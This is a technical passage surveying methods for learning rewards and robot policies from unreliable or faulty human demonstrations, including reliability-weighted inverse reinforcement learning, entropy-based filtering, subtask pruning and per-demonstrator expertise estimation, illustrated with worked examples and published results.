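The first step has no exact formula, so Zheng and colleagues made it manageable by writing the Laplace distribution as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. For each demonstration, the program estimates γ under a Gaussian prior with variance v, sets v to √E[γ²]/b, and repeats. A typical γ of 0.3 gives a standard deviation of 0.49, and a typical γ of 2 gives 1.28. Evidence that a demonstration is unreliable therefore widens its Gaussian, which allows an even lower reliability estimate. The estimates usually settled within ten rounds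 and needed fewer than 80 random samples on average.

The alternation can also reinforce an early mistake. If the first estimate of a detour's cost is too low, drivers who avoid the detour look unreliable, and they have less influence on the next estimate.

### Grid worlds and Shenzhen taxis

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on grid worlds of several sizes. Each square had a random cost, and the agent had to reach an exit at the lowest total cost. They gave each simulated run a single α, around 0.1 for 10% of the runs and around 0.9 for the rest. They compared the method with the version that has a Gaussian prior and with ordinary Bayesian IRL, which treats every run as equally reliable.

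They used four measures:

- the squared error of the learned rewards;
- how highly the learned policy ranked the actions that were best under the true rewards;
- the average estimated reliability of the good runs divided by that of the bad ones;
- the AUROC of the estimated reliability as a detector of bad runs.

Ordinary Bayesian IRL has no reliabilities, so the average probability of a run's actions was used instead. The Laplace version did best on all four measures at every grid size, and ordinary Bayesian IRL did poorly on all of them.

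This was a favourable test, because the simulated demonstrators followed the same formula as the learner and the researchers had carefully tuned the prior. The bad runs were also careless but still favoured better moves. When two moves differ in value by 10, a demonstrator with an α of 0.1 picks the better one 73% of the time.

The second test used over 3,000 taxi trips in a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. The researchers held back 15% of the trips for testing, all with passengers on board. They built the training data so that 10% of the trips were either vacant or obvious detours that people had labelled. Vacant trips count as anomalous because the drivers are looking for passengers instead of heading for a destination. Trips to different destinations are separate planning problems but share the same road costs.

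Nobody knows the true road costs, so the researchers measured how well each method predicted the test trips. With the Laplace version, the negative log-likelihood of most trips was around 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of 96% for each choice the driver made. Both baselines did significantly worse. The Laplace version was also better at detecting vacant trips in training sets from four days. Good predictions are only indirect evidence about the costs, since different costs can lead to the same routes.

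Zheng and colleagues varied b² from 0.5 to 4 and found that detection was not very sensitive to it, though it could get worse at high values. A high b² makes the model less likely to treat any driver as unreliable, so bad trips keep more of their influence. In the junction example, after one wrong turn, an α of 0.1 is 3.1 times as plausible as an α of 1 when b² is 0.5, but only 0.43 times as plausible when b² is 4.

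### Separate road costs or shared feature weights

The method learns a separate cost for each road segment, so evidence about one road doesn't help it estimate the costs of similar roads elsewhere. It therefore has little reliable evidence about the cost of a road that only vacant taxis use.

Zheng and colleagues left features to future work, but the change to the mathematics is small. With a linear reward, Q(s, a) = θ·μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the expected feature total after taking action a. For fixed reliabilities, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

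Σᵢ αᵢ [μ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Σ_b π_αᵢ(b | sᵢ) μ(sᵢ, b)],

where π_αᵢ is the policy of a driver with reliability αᵢ. This is again demonstrated features minus predicted features, with αᵢ as the demonstration weight. The program can now use trips on other roads to recognise a detour on a rarely used one. But a bad trip that it fails to recognise now affects every road with the same features.

Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned feature weights together with a single confidence level for the whole dataset. They tested this on 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis. The road network had 20,518 segments, but the reward needed only a few weights for properties such as road type, speed limit, number of lanes and angle of turn. Their method predicted routes better than both maximum entropy IRL and the same approach with a fixed confidence level. Because all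 drivers share one confidence level, the method can allow for careless driving overall but cannot give one driver less influence than another.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares the two kinds of reward on a far larger scale. Across nine metropolitan areas, Bayesian IRL with a linear reward on road features exactly predicted 45.2% of car routes. A separate reward for every segment raised this to 49.0%, and combining segment rewards with a neural network on the features raised it to 49.9%. However, segment rewards alone made the recorded routes much less probable. Their average negative log-likelihood was 26.8, compared with 3.9 for the linear reward. This matters for detecting unreliable drivers because the estimate of α depends on those probabilities.

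Segment rewards can also correct errors in the features. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. If the reward had depended only on features, an estimate of the drivers' reliability would have wrongly penalized them for the map's error. The robot that Bobu and colleagues tested made the same mistake when it lacked a feature.

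But a segment reward can just as easily favour a road that many drivers take out of bad habit. The Google Maps researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length before training, but did not estimate each driver's reliability. They still expect some learned rewards not to reflect what travellers want.

### Rare mistakes and shared habits

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) argues that Zheng and colleagues' method relies on a prior that mostly depends on the task, and that it can handle at most 10% random noise and no structured adversarial behaviour.

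The evidence for the first two points is weak. Zheng and colleagues used the same prior settings for the grid worlds and the taxis, and detection changed little over a fairly wide range of b. The 10% figure is the share of bad runs in both of their experiments, and they did not test what share would make the method fail. Hussein and colleagues did not include the method in their experiments.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes a different limit, which is that the method needs a majority of expert demonstrations to tell which ones are anomalous. The formula supports this because, at a junction with two roads, swapping the roads' labels changes only the sign of the value gap. So if 60% of drivers take the detour, the best fit rates the detour as the better road and the other 40% of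 drivers as less reliable.

The point about structured errors is stronger. Errors are more dangerous when many of them make the same road look attractive. The method detected the trips of vacant taxis fairly well compared with the baselines, even though their drivers have a purpose. But this probably doesn't contradict the point, because the drivers are probably heading in many different directions and so don't all favor the same road.

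Choi and Kim tested both sorts of error on a 24×24 grid. In one experiment, the demonstrators chose at random among actions whose value was within a set tolerance of the best. When the tolerance was large, the learned policies did better than the demonstrators, and the method that estimated confidence did best. In the other experiment, the demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead, and none of the learned policies did better than them, even with the method that estimated confidence. Choi and Kim explain that their model assumes a constant level of suboptimality, while someone who plans only a few steps ahead acts well up to that point and randomly afterwards.

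In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) compared how three kinds of noise affect ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which does not estimate reliability. He used a 5×5 grid and datasets of 200 simulated runs, and repeated each test 100 times. He compared the reward learned from noisy runs with one learned from clean runs, then checked whether the best policy for the noisy reward reached the goal.

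| Noise | How he produced it | Change in reward at the highest level | Failures to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | At each step, a random move with probability up to 0.8 | 120% | 2 of 100 at a probability of 0.7, and 17 at 0.8 |
| Bias | The same randomly distorted policy for all runs, with up to 40% of its action probabilities altered | About 35% | Some at 5%, and more from 15% upwards |
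| Sparse noise | Up to 80% of runs made a wrong move at half of their steps | Just over 60% | None |

Bias changed the reward least on average but caused failures at the lowest level tested. This is probably because random mistakes partly cancel out across 200 runs, while bias pushes every run the same way at the same squares. The percentages are not directly comparable, because each kind of noise uses its own scale.

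Ordinary IRL also reached the goal every time under sparse noise, the problem that Zheng and colleagues set out to solve. But reaching the goal on a 25-square grid is an easy test. Route planning also depends on how much worse one road is than another, and a 60% change in the reward could easily alter the chosen route.

The thesis does not show how much hidden reliabilities would help with bias, but the junction example suggests that a single reliability per run would do little. Suppose a driver passes ten junctions, each with a value gap of 3, and makes the correct turn at nine but always makes the same wrong turn at the tenth. An α of 1 explains this run about eleven times as well as an α of 0.1, so the habitual wrong turn keeps almost its full influence on the road costs. Giving every action its own α would reduce that influence, but only as long as most other drivers turn correctly there.

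## Removing adversarial demonstrations by their disagreement with the rest

A reliability estimate works best when unreliable demonstrators make random mistakes. Hussein and colleagues raised this point against Zheng and colleagues, and designed their own method for adversarial demonstrations. In a second 2021 paper, *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a robot how to make tea but leaves out the water or the tea bag. The person may just be tired, and every movement may look smooth and confident.

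Robust maximum entropy behaviour cloning gives each demonstration d a weight w_d between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations the designer assumes are trustworthy. Within that limit, the method picks the weights that make the fitted policy least random. The idea is that correct demonstrations take similar actions in similar situations, so a demonstration that contradicts them makes the actions harder to predict.

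### The min-max problem

The program measures randomness by entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible actions. A certain choice has an entropy of 0, and a coin flip between two actions has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. The full problem is

min_w max_π −Σ_d w_d Σ_s p_d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

subject to

Σ_d w_d Σ_s p_d(s) Σ_a φᵢ(s, a) [π(a | s) − π_d(a | s)] = 0 for every feature i,

Σ_a π(a | s) = 1 for every state s,

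Σ_d w_d = M, and 0 ≤ w_d ≤ 1 for every demonstration d.

Here p_d(s) is the fraction of run d's steps spent in state s, and π_d(a | s) is how often the run takes action a in that state. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and finds the most random policy that the constraints allow, as maximum entropy IRL does for trajectories. The outer minimisation then searches for the weights that make this policy least random.

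The first constraint applies the feature matching of maximum entropy IRL to the weighted demonstrations. A demonstration with a weight of zero drops out of both the policy's average and the demonstrators' average, so the policy doesn't have to match it. Both averages use the states that the demonstrators visited, so solving the program doesn't require a simulator or any calculation of which states the policy would reach.

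The solution of the inner problem is

π(a | s) = exp(λ·φ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·φ(s, b)),

where λ holds one multiplier per feature. This looks like the noisily rational model with λ in place of θ, but λ is not a recovered reward. Suppose that turning left at the gate leads to the puddle twenty metres later, and "turns left" is one of the features. The fit gives left turns a negative multiplier, and the policy then avoids left turns even in a yard where the puddle is on the right. A reward would put the negative number on the water and leave it to planning to find out which turn leads there. Hussein and colleagues say plainly that the method learns no reward. They add that the same demonstration weights could go into maximum entropy IRL, but they did not test this.

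Solving the inner problem by its dual turns the whole thing into a single minimisation over w and λ:

min (1/M) Σ_d w_d ℓ_d(λ),

where ℓ_d(λ) is the average of −ln π(a | s) over the steps of run d. It is large if the policy predicts the run badly. For a fixed policy and a whole number M, the best choice is a weight of 1 for the M runs that the policy predicts best and 0 for the rest. Statisticians call this approach trimmed likelihood. The difficulty is that the policy depends on the weights and the weights on the policy, so the problem can have several local solutions. The researchers' solver improves both in small steps and may stop at one that is not the best overall.

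### Three dry runs against two wet ones

The yard with one crossing per run has a single state, two actions and one feature, so the policy's chance of getting wet equals the wet runs' share of the total weight. With three dry runs, two wet runs and M = 3, equal weights of 0.6 give a wet share of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.67. Weights of 1 for the dry runs and 0 for the wet runs reduce the entropy to 0, so the program drops the wet runs.

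| Runs | M | Wet shares that the weights allow | Least random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dry, 2 wet | 3 | 0 to 0.67 | 0: drops the wet runs |
| 2 dry, 3 wet | 3 | 0.33 to 1 | 1: drops the dry runs |
| Either set | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 tie |
| 3 dry, 2 wet | 4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25: keeps some wet data |

In the second row, the good runs disagree with the rest, so the program drops them. In the third, either group can fill the quota alone, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. In the fourth, M is larger than the number of good runs, so the program has to give a total weight of 1 to the wet runs.

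The first row also has a local solution. Keeping both wet runs and one dry run gives an entropy of 0.64, and moving a little weight back to the other dry runs raises the entropy. A solver that starts nearby would stop there.

Variation among the good runs weakens the method. Suppose the features record which side of the puddle each run passes, and two of the three dry runs pass to the left and one to the right. Keeping the three dry runs now gives an entropy of 0.64, the same as keeping the two wet runs and one dry run. Entropy no longer separates the two sets, even though the side has nothing to do with staying dry.

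### How M affects the reward weights

Hussein and Begum, in *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning* (2022), suggest setting M to half the number of demonstrations and report that the results are not sensitive to its value. Half is a sensible choice for detection because it is the smallest value that a minority of the demonstrations can never reach on its own.

M matters much more for reward weights. In the earlier set of 19 dry runs and 6 wet ones, one wet run is an honest mistake and the other five are bad. The table shows the puddle weight that maximum entropy IRL would learn from the weighted runs.

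| M | Total weight of dry runs | Total weight of wet runs | Puddle weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 6 | −1.15 |
| 22 | 19 | 3 | −1.85 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | −2.94 |
| 19 or less | M | 0 | minus infinity |

The robot prefers the dry route in every row, but the longest detour it would accept to stay dry ranges from 11 metres to unlimited. Only M = 20, the true number of honest runs, gives the right answer. The recommended value, half of the runs, would remove the honest slip along with the bad runs, because the least random runs contain no slips. The size of a reward weight depends on how often people slip, so the method is safer for choosing a policy's training data than for preparing data for IRL.

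### Grids, control tasks and tea

Hussein and colleagues first tested the method on a 5×5 grid, where the agent had to travel from the lower left corner to the upper right. The weights they report add up to 1.

| Demonstrations | Weights | Accuracy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 0.5 each | 100% |
| Two correct, one adversarial | 0.5 each for the correct, 0 for the other | 83% |
| Two correct, three random | 0.5 each for the correct, 0 for the others | 92% |

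The bad runs had no weight, so they cannot have directly caused the lower accuracy in the last two rows. A more likely cause is that the two correct runs took different routes only in the first condition. In each of the others, both took the same route, which left the policy with less to learn from.

The third condition shows that good runs don't always need a majority. The three wet runs in the yard were kept because they agreed with each other, but random runs disagree with each other as well as with the correct ones, so no set that includes them has low entropy.

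The next tests used Acrobot and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each dataset had six runs from an expert policy, and the researchers made some of them adversarial by flipping the actions, so that in Mountain Car the altered run pushed the opposite way from the expert. With six correct runs, the method did worse than three reward-based imitation methods, which drew 1.5 million extra samples from the simulator. With two of the six flipped, it gave those two a weight of 0 and the four correct runs a weight of 1, and its performance held while the other methods got worse. These weights add up to four, so M matched the number of good runs, which a designer would not normally know.

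Once bad runs outnumbered good ones, every method scored about as badly as random behaviour. The robust method's policy may not have been random, though, because its objective should make it follow a consistent majority, and a car that keeps pushing the wrong way also fails to climb the hill.

Three people each made tea 12 times, adding the ingredients in any order. Hussein and colleagues described the task with seven actions and 128 states, using features that recorded which actions came before which. They then added faulty runs that each left out an ingredient. Plain behaviour cloning chose fewer correct actions with every addition, while the robust method kept choosing the correct action 100% of the time until the faulty runs outnumbered the correct ones. The researchers taught a two-armed YuMi robot the individual movements by hand, and it made the tea by following the learned policy.

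Hussein and Begum extended the method to video, since the original needs a small number of hand-picked features. They split each video into subtasks, extracted features automatically and solved the same min-max problem. With 10 correct tea-making videos and between one and eight incorrect ones, the method flagged every incorrect video, even when these made up 44% of the set. On average, 17% of the flagged videos were correct. On a public set of salad-making videos, it also flagged every incorrect one, but 27% of the flagged videos were correct. They attribute the false alarms to local solutions or poor features. Setting M to half may also contribute, since with 10 correct videos and two incorrect ones it leaves room for only six.

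The same study included videos in which the tea bag goes in after the milk and sugar, a less common order. The researchers labelled these videos suboptimal, and the method gave them lower weights than videos of the common order. But they all end with a good cup of tea, so a designer who discarded every low-weight video would lose a valid way to make tea.

In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) use a median of means instead of judging individual runs. This method splits the data into blocks, averages the loss in each block and takes the median of the averages. They proved that the learned policy has nearly the same error as cloning on clean data, even when a constant fraction of the data consists of arbitrary outliers. The number of blocks has a role similar to that of M. Each bad example can spoil a different block, so there must be more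 than twice as many blocks as bad examples to guarantee that most blocks are clean. If a fifth of the data is bad, each block can hold at most two examples.

### Learning the weights with a neural encoder

Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, work with camera images and continuous robot movements, where neither a short list of features nor a table of actions is practical. Their first stage trains a neural encoder, which turns each image and sensor reading into a vector, together with a cloned policy and one weight per demonstration. It minimises

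L = (c/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_(s,a)∈τᵢ (π(s) − a)² + h Σᵢ wᵢ ‖G − gᵢ‖ + q Σᵢ wᵢ ‖Z − zᵢ‖ + k(mN − Σᵢ wᵢ)²,

where N is the number of demonstrations and π(s) is the action that the policy predicts. The first term penalises runs whose actions the policy predicts badly. The second compares each run's final encoded state gᵢ with the weighted average G, and the third compares its whole encoded path zᵢ with the average path Z. The designer chooses c, h, q and k.

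The last term is a softer version of M. The designer guesses the share m of good demonstrations, and the term penalises weights that don't add up to mN. Without it, weights of zero for every run would make the other terms vanish. Let eᵢ be everything that multiplies wᵢ in the first three terms. Treating G and Z as fixed, raising wᵢ lowers L only if

eᵢ < 2k(mN − Σⱼ wⱼ).

Suppose there are 60 runs, m is 2/3 and k is 1. If the weights add up to 39, one short of the target of 40, runs with an inconsistency below 2 gain weight and the others lose it.

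This stage is BED, which Sojib and Begum (2024) introduced in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*. They assume that most runs are correct and that correct runs resemble each other more than incorrect runs do. They tested BED on data from 15 people with no experience of robots, mixed with expert runs so that a fifth of each dataset was bad. On the task of putting a can in a bin, BED missed 2 of 30 clumsy but successful runs, 4 of 30 failed runs, and 13 of 30 runs in which an expert had deliberately done the wrong thing. The deliberate errors are the closest to adversarial demonstrations, and they were hard to catch because the expert moved as efficiently as in the correct runs. On two of the other four tasks, BED caught deliberate errors at least as well as failed runs.

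Removing the runs that BED flagged still helped a lot. On data with failed runs, success at fitting a nut onto a peg rose from 23% to 52%, and a real robot went from never closing a drawer to always closing it. A low m discards good runs along with bad ones. With 150 runs, 15 of them bad, an m of 0.6 makes the program discard 60 runs, at least 45 of them good.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, warn that good demonstrations may not be the majority in data from novices. They score each run separately by the total power in the frequencies of the robot arm's motion, on the theory that jerky runs have more of it. When they removed the worst-scoring half of two novice datasets, the remaining runs had almost the highest possible average quality. However, the score may not measure jerkiness, because by Parseval's theorem,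 power summed over all frequencies equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. The score therefore largely favors short runs. Novices do tend to be slow, but someone who quickly makes tea without water would still get a good score. The paper explicitly excludes adversarial demonstrations from its scope.

### Removing parts instead of whole runs

Discarding a whole demonstration for one mistake is expensive when a person can record only a dozen. GiB's second stage therefore judges subtasks, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer. For each subtask, it takes the encoded states from the runs with a weight of 1 and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. It then scores every state z in that subtask, in good and bad runs alike, by its Mahalanobis distance

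√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

which measures distance from the mean relative to the usual spread. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. GiB averages the distance over each subtask and removes the ρ subtasks with the highest averages. This can save the sound half of a bad run and also remove a mistake from a run that the first stage accepted.

The simulated tests combined 30 or 40 expert runs with 20 or 30 novice runs. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on the remaining data.

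| Task | All data | Expert runs only | BED, whole runs removed | GiB, subtasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Mug in drawer | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Coffee pod | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Kitchen, seven steps | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Removing bad demonstrations raised the result from 0.65 to 0.71. Keeping their sound parts added another 0.02, which is within the variation between training runs.

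The difference was much larger on a real robot that put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and closed it. GiB succeeded 70% of the time, BED 45%, and policies trained on all the data or only on the good runs 15% each. Two of the researchers recorded the 60 demonstrations and imitated common errors in 20 of them. The 15% for good runs alone is odd, because BED would have trained on the same data if it had removed exactly the 20 bad runs, yet it succeeded three times as often. Either BED's labelling mistakes happened to help or results varied a lot from one policy to the next. Such variation could also account for part of GiB's lead.

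GiB adds a second number for the designer to choose. On the nut task, the best value of ρ was 40 subtasks out of 140, and higher and lower values both reduced success. Finding it required training a separate policy for each value. The method also assumes that every run has the same sequence of subtasks, so a run may be divided incorrectly if someone drops the mug and tries again.

Sojib and colleagues tested BED on good runs that differ from each other. They recorded 20 runs that lifted a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right handle and 20 with errors. BED flagged all the runs with errors because the encoder had learned to place left-handle and right-handle lifts close together. The entropy method would do worse with features that record the handle, because neither way of lifting was in the majority. But each way was as common as the errors, so the test didn't cover a rare way of lifting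 the pot.

Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, also keeps the sound parts of bad runs but finds them by comparison with a set of runs guaranteed to be clean, so the good runs don't have to be a majority. The method cuts each run into two or three equal parts and measures each part's similarity to the clean runs in two ways. The occupancy measure is high if a part often has the same actions in the same states as the clean runs. The Fréchet distance is low if two paths stay close from start to finish, even if they share no states. A classifier accepts or rejects each part based on these two numbers. If it rejects a part that earns nearly as much reward as the clean runs, a second rule accepts it anyway, which protects good but unusual solutions. The program then trains a separate policy for each part of the task and links them.

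The test used 1,000 runs of a simulated moon landing, in which the attacker knew how to steer the craft off course. These results are for runs cut in half.

| Where the attacker changed actions | Runs changed | Actions changed per run | Accepted | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 60% | 30% | First half | 144 | 277 |
| End | 90% | 60% | First half | −49 | 262 |
| End | 90% | 90% | Nothing | −528 | 269 |
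| Beginning | 60% | 30% | Nothing | −228 | 269 |

Early changes spoiled the whole run because the craft never got back on course. When the method accepted nothing, it always scored 268.76, presumably because it then trained only on the clean runs. Keeping sound parts gave scores between 261 and 277, so most of the recovery came from the clean set. The sound parts might matter more with only a few clean runs, but Dasgupta did not test that. The method also needs the reward function to apply its second rule and to label the classifier's training data, so it can't help a designer who is trying to learn that function.

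Removing a bad run can also remove useful behaviour that good runs lack. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), on the lessons of a robot-learning competition, points out that flawed runs often show how to recover from a mistake. One team found that such recoveries were short compared with the bad behaviour around them, so keeping a whole run could still do more harm than good. The paper recommends labelling segments as progress, failure or recovery. *SCIZOR* (2025) already works on short segments. It uses a segment's first and last frames to estimate how much progress the segment makes, and removes those with too little, along with near-duplicates. A progress score doesn't depend on what the majority does, but a recovery that starts by backing away from the goal could easily score too low and be removed.

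Removing part of a run creates a problem for reward learning that policy learning doesn't have. Maximum entropy IRL compares the feature totals of whole runs. If someone crosses the yard in 60 metres and a filter removes the last 10, the run's distance total becomes 50 metres, shorter than any real route, and the fit overestimates how much people dislike walking. Maximum likelihood IRL avoids this because it scores each action separately, so removing steps only removes their terms from the sum.

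## Estimating each demonstrator's skill instead of excluding anyone

Filtering requires deciding which demonstrations, or which parts of them, are good enough to keep. If the dataset records who gave each demonstration, a learner can instead keep everything and estimate how each person departs from what the task requires. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) does this with a method called IRLEED. Its predecessor, ILEED, from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), clones actions and treats every mistake as noise. IRLEED also accounts for people who are consistently wrong about what matters.

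### A personal error and a personal precision

In IRLEED, demonstrator i acts on the reward weights θ + ε_i, where θ is common to everyone and ε_i is a personal error. Each person also has their own β_i, the rationality parameter from earlier sections, which Beliaev and Pedarsani call precision. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a run is

P(τ | θ, ε_i, β_i) ∝ exp(β_i (θ + ε_i)·φ(τ)).

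Low precision and wrong priorities look different as long as there is more than one feature. Suppose the true weights are −3 for the puddle and −1 for the flower bed. A demonstrator who acts on −1.5 and −0.5 has the right priorities but half the precision. One who acts on −1.5 and −1 cares too much about the flower bed relative to the puddle, which no value of β_i alone can produce.

To fit the model, write u_i = β_i(θ + ε_i). For one person, this is ordinary maximum entropy IRL with weights u_i, so the gradient with respect to u_i is the familiar gap g_i between that person's average feature totals and the model's prediction for them. The chain rule then gives

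∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ β_i g_i,
∂L/∂ε_i = β_i g_i,
∂L/∂β_i = (θ + ε_i)·g_i.

Precise people therefore have more influence on the shared weights. The second gradient matches each person's own features. The third raises β_i when someone's runs earn more, under that person's own version of the reward, than the model predicts. The program alternates between computing everyone's policy and updating the three sets of numbers.

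Setting every ε_i to 0 and every β_i to 1 leaves only the first gradient, which becomes a plain sum of gaps. This is maximum entropy IRL on the pooled data. Beliaev and Pedarsani proved that the policy from this fit earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward if they all supply the same number of runs.

### What the penalty on personal errors assumes

The likelihood depends only on the u_i, so adding a vector to θ and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves the likelihood unchanged. In the extreme case, θ is zero and each ε_i holds that person's entire reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true θ is only one of many best fits, so they cannot guarantee recovering it. In the neural-network version of IRLEED, they penalise the squared size of the personal errors because they assume each person's reward differs only slightly from a common one.

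With linear rewards, the penalised objective is L − (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖ε_i‖². (The designer also has to fix the scale of β, which the data cannot determine.) At the best fit the derivatives are zero, so

Σᵢ β_i g_i = 0 and β_i g_i = λ ε_i for every i.

Summing the second equation over all demonstrators gives Σᵢ ε_i = 0, so the estimated errors always cancel, even if the true errors do not.

Suppose three people make many crossings of the yard. The true puddle weight is −2.94, their personal errors are −1.5, 0 and +1.5, and everyone has a β of 1. They get wet on 1.2%, 5% and 19% of crossings. With a very light penalty on the personal errors, θ is the average of the three personal weights, which is −2.94. With a very heavy penalty, the estimated errors shrink to zero and θ returns to the pooled estimate of −2.38. At ten metres per unit of reward, the robot would accept a detour of 29 metres to avoid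 a puddle with the first estimate and 24 metres with the second.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose that glare makes the puddle look shallower to all three people, which adds 1.5 to each of their weights.

| | Crossings with wet wheels | Pooled estimate | IRLEED with a light penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal errors only | 1.2%, 5%, 19% | −2.38 | −2.94 |
| Personal errors and glare | 5%, 19%, 52% | −1.09 | −1.44 |

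IRLEED's estimate moves by exactly 1.5, and the robot now takes no detour longer than 14 metres. The estimated personal errors are still −1.5, 0 and +1.5, and the model fits the data as well as before, so the output doesn't show the problem.

This holds for any bias b that all demonstrators share. Suppose person i acts on θ* + b + e_i, where θ* is the true reward and the individual errors e_i average zero. The program can include b either in θ or in every ε_i. Both fit the data equally well, but the second makes the ε_i larger, so the penalty on ε_i leads the program to choose θ = θ* + b.

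Recruiting more people reduces only the individual part of the error. If the shared bias is b and individual errors have a standard deviation of s, the typical error in the average of N people's weights is √(b² + s²/N). With s = 1.5 and no shared bias, the typical error falls from 0.87 with three people to 0.15 with a hundred. With a shared bias of 1.5, it falls only from 1.73 to 1.51.

Real people share biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This is the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. If we assume people make only random mistakes, we could conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines, and averaging over many students would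 make us more confident in that conclusion.

### How IRLEED performed

None of IRLEED's simulated tests included a systematic shared bias. In the first test, five demonstrators each gave 40 runs in a grid world where every square had its own reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's reward errors from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and tried 121 combinations of precision and error size, with 100 random seeds each. On average, IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward than those of maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators acted precisely on badly distorted rewards.

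For harder tasks, they added the personal terms to IQ-Learn, an IRL method that represents the reward and the policy with a single value function. The table shows results on Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, when the methods learned only from recorded data. Three simulated demonstrators supplied the runs, and a score of 1 matches the best demonstrator. High accuracy means no personal errors.

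| Precision | Accuracy | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Low | High | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| High | Low | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| High | High | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

ILEED performed worse than the best demonstrator whenever demonstrators made personal errors, which its model cannot represent. IRLEED had no advantage on clean data. The simulated demonstrators followed nearly the same formula as the learner, as in Zheng and colleagues' grid worlds.

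The test with human data used two Atari games. The demonstrations came from a trained policy and from recordings of skilled human players. These are the average game scores over five seeds.

| Training data | Space Invaders, IQ-Learn | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Qbert, IQ-Learn | Qbert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Human players | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
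| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

IRLEED benefited from the human recordings, while IQ-Learn gained almost nothing from them. This is weak evidence about human skill, because the people played better than the trained policy (1,801 against 1,285 on Space Invaders). Their recordings were hard to use because they came from browser screenshots with different colours and timing. IRLEED's personal terms probably absorbed some of that mismatch. That is useful for combining datasets, but it is different from correcting poor demonstrations.

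Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED on Hopper, the one-legged robot, using combined data from an expert, a half-trained policy and a barely trained one. IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn on the mixture, but worse than training on the expert's data alone. If a designer can reliably tell who the expert is, excluding the others may still be better.

Pan and colleagues came closer to testing a shared bias, since all the bad actions in their data came from the same half-trained policy. On the Ant robot, ILEED scored 1,428, plain cloning 1,342 and their own method 6,085. Their method had an advantage because it could use the simulator for training and ILEED could not. They did not include IRLEED in the comparison.

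Their skill estimates were less accurate when all the demonstrators were poor. When the demonstrators' shares of optimal actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error in the estimates was below 0.004. When the shares ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the method overestimated them by 0.03 to 0.13 on average but still ranked the six demonstrators correctly.

### Separating the task from personal style

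People can also differ in style without being wrong. Clustering by goal would learn a separate reward for each style, and each reward would then rest on only part of the data. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, instead split the reward for style i into a shared task reward R₀ and a style reward R̃_i:

R_i = R₀ + α_i R̃_i,

where α_i sets how much the style counts. This resembles θ + ε_i, except that R̃_i is a preference the designer may want to keep. Their method, REPRESENT, works in three steps:

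1. For each style, learn an initial reward and policy from its demonstrations.
2. Add increasing amounts of random noise to the policy, and fit a smooth curve that relates the amount of noise to the score under the initial reward.
3. Train networks for R₀ and every R̃_i so that the total reward of each noisy run matches the curve.

A penalty on the squared style rewards moves as much of the reward as possible into R₀, and another term in the objective keeps the styles distinguishable. Because less noise means a higher score, the learned reward can favour behaviour better than any demonstration. REPRESENT shares this idea with methods based on ranked demonstrations.

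Xue and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, each with two styles and deliberately half-trained demonstrators. The table gives the true reward of policies trained on R₀. The D-REX method creates its own rankings by adding noise, without separating styles.

| Task | Demonstrations | REPRESENT | D-REX | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,393 | 1,692 | 1 | 1,102 |
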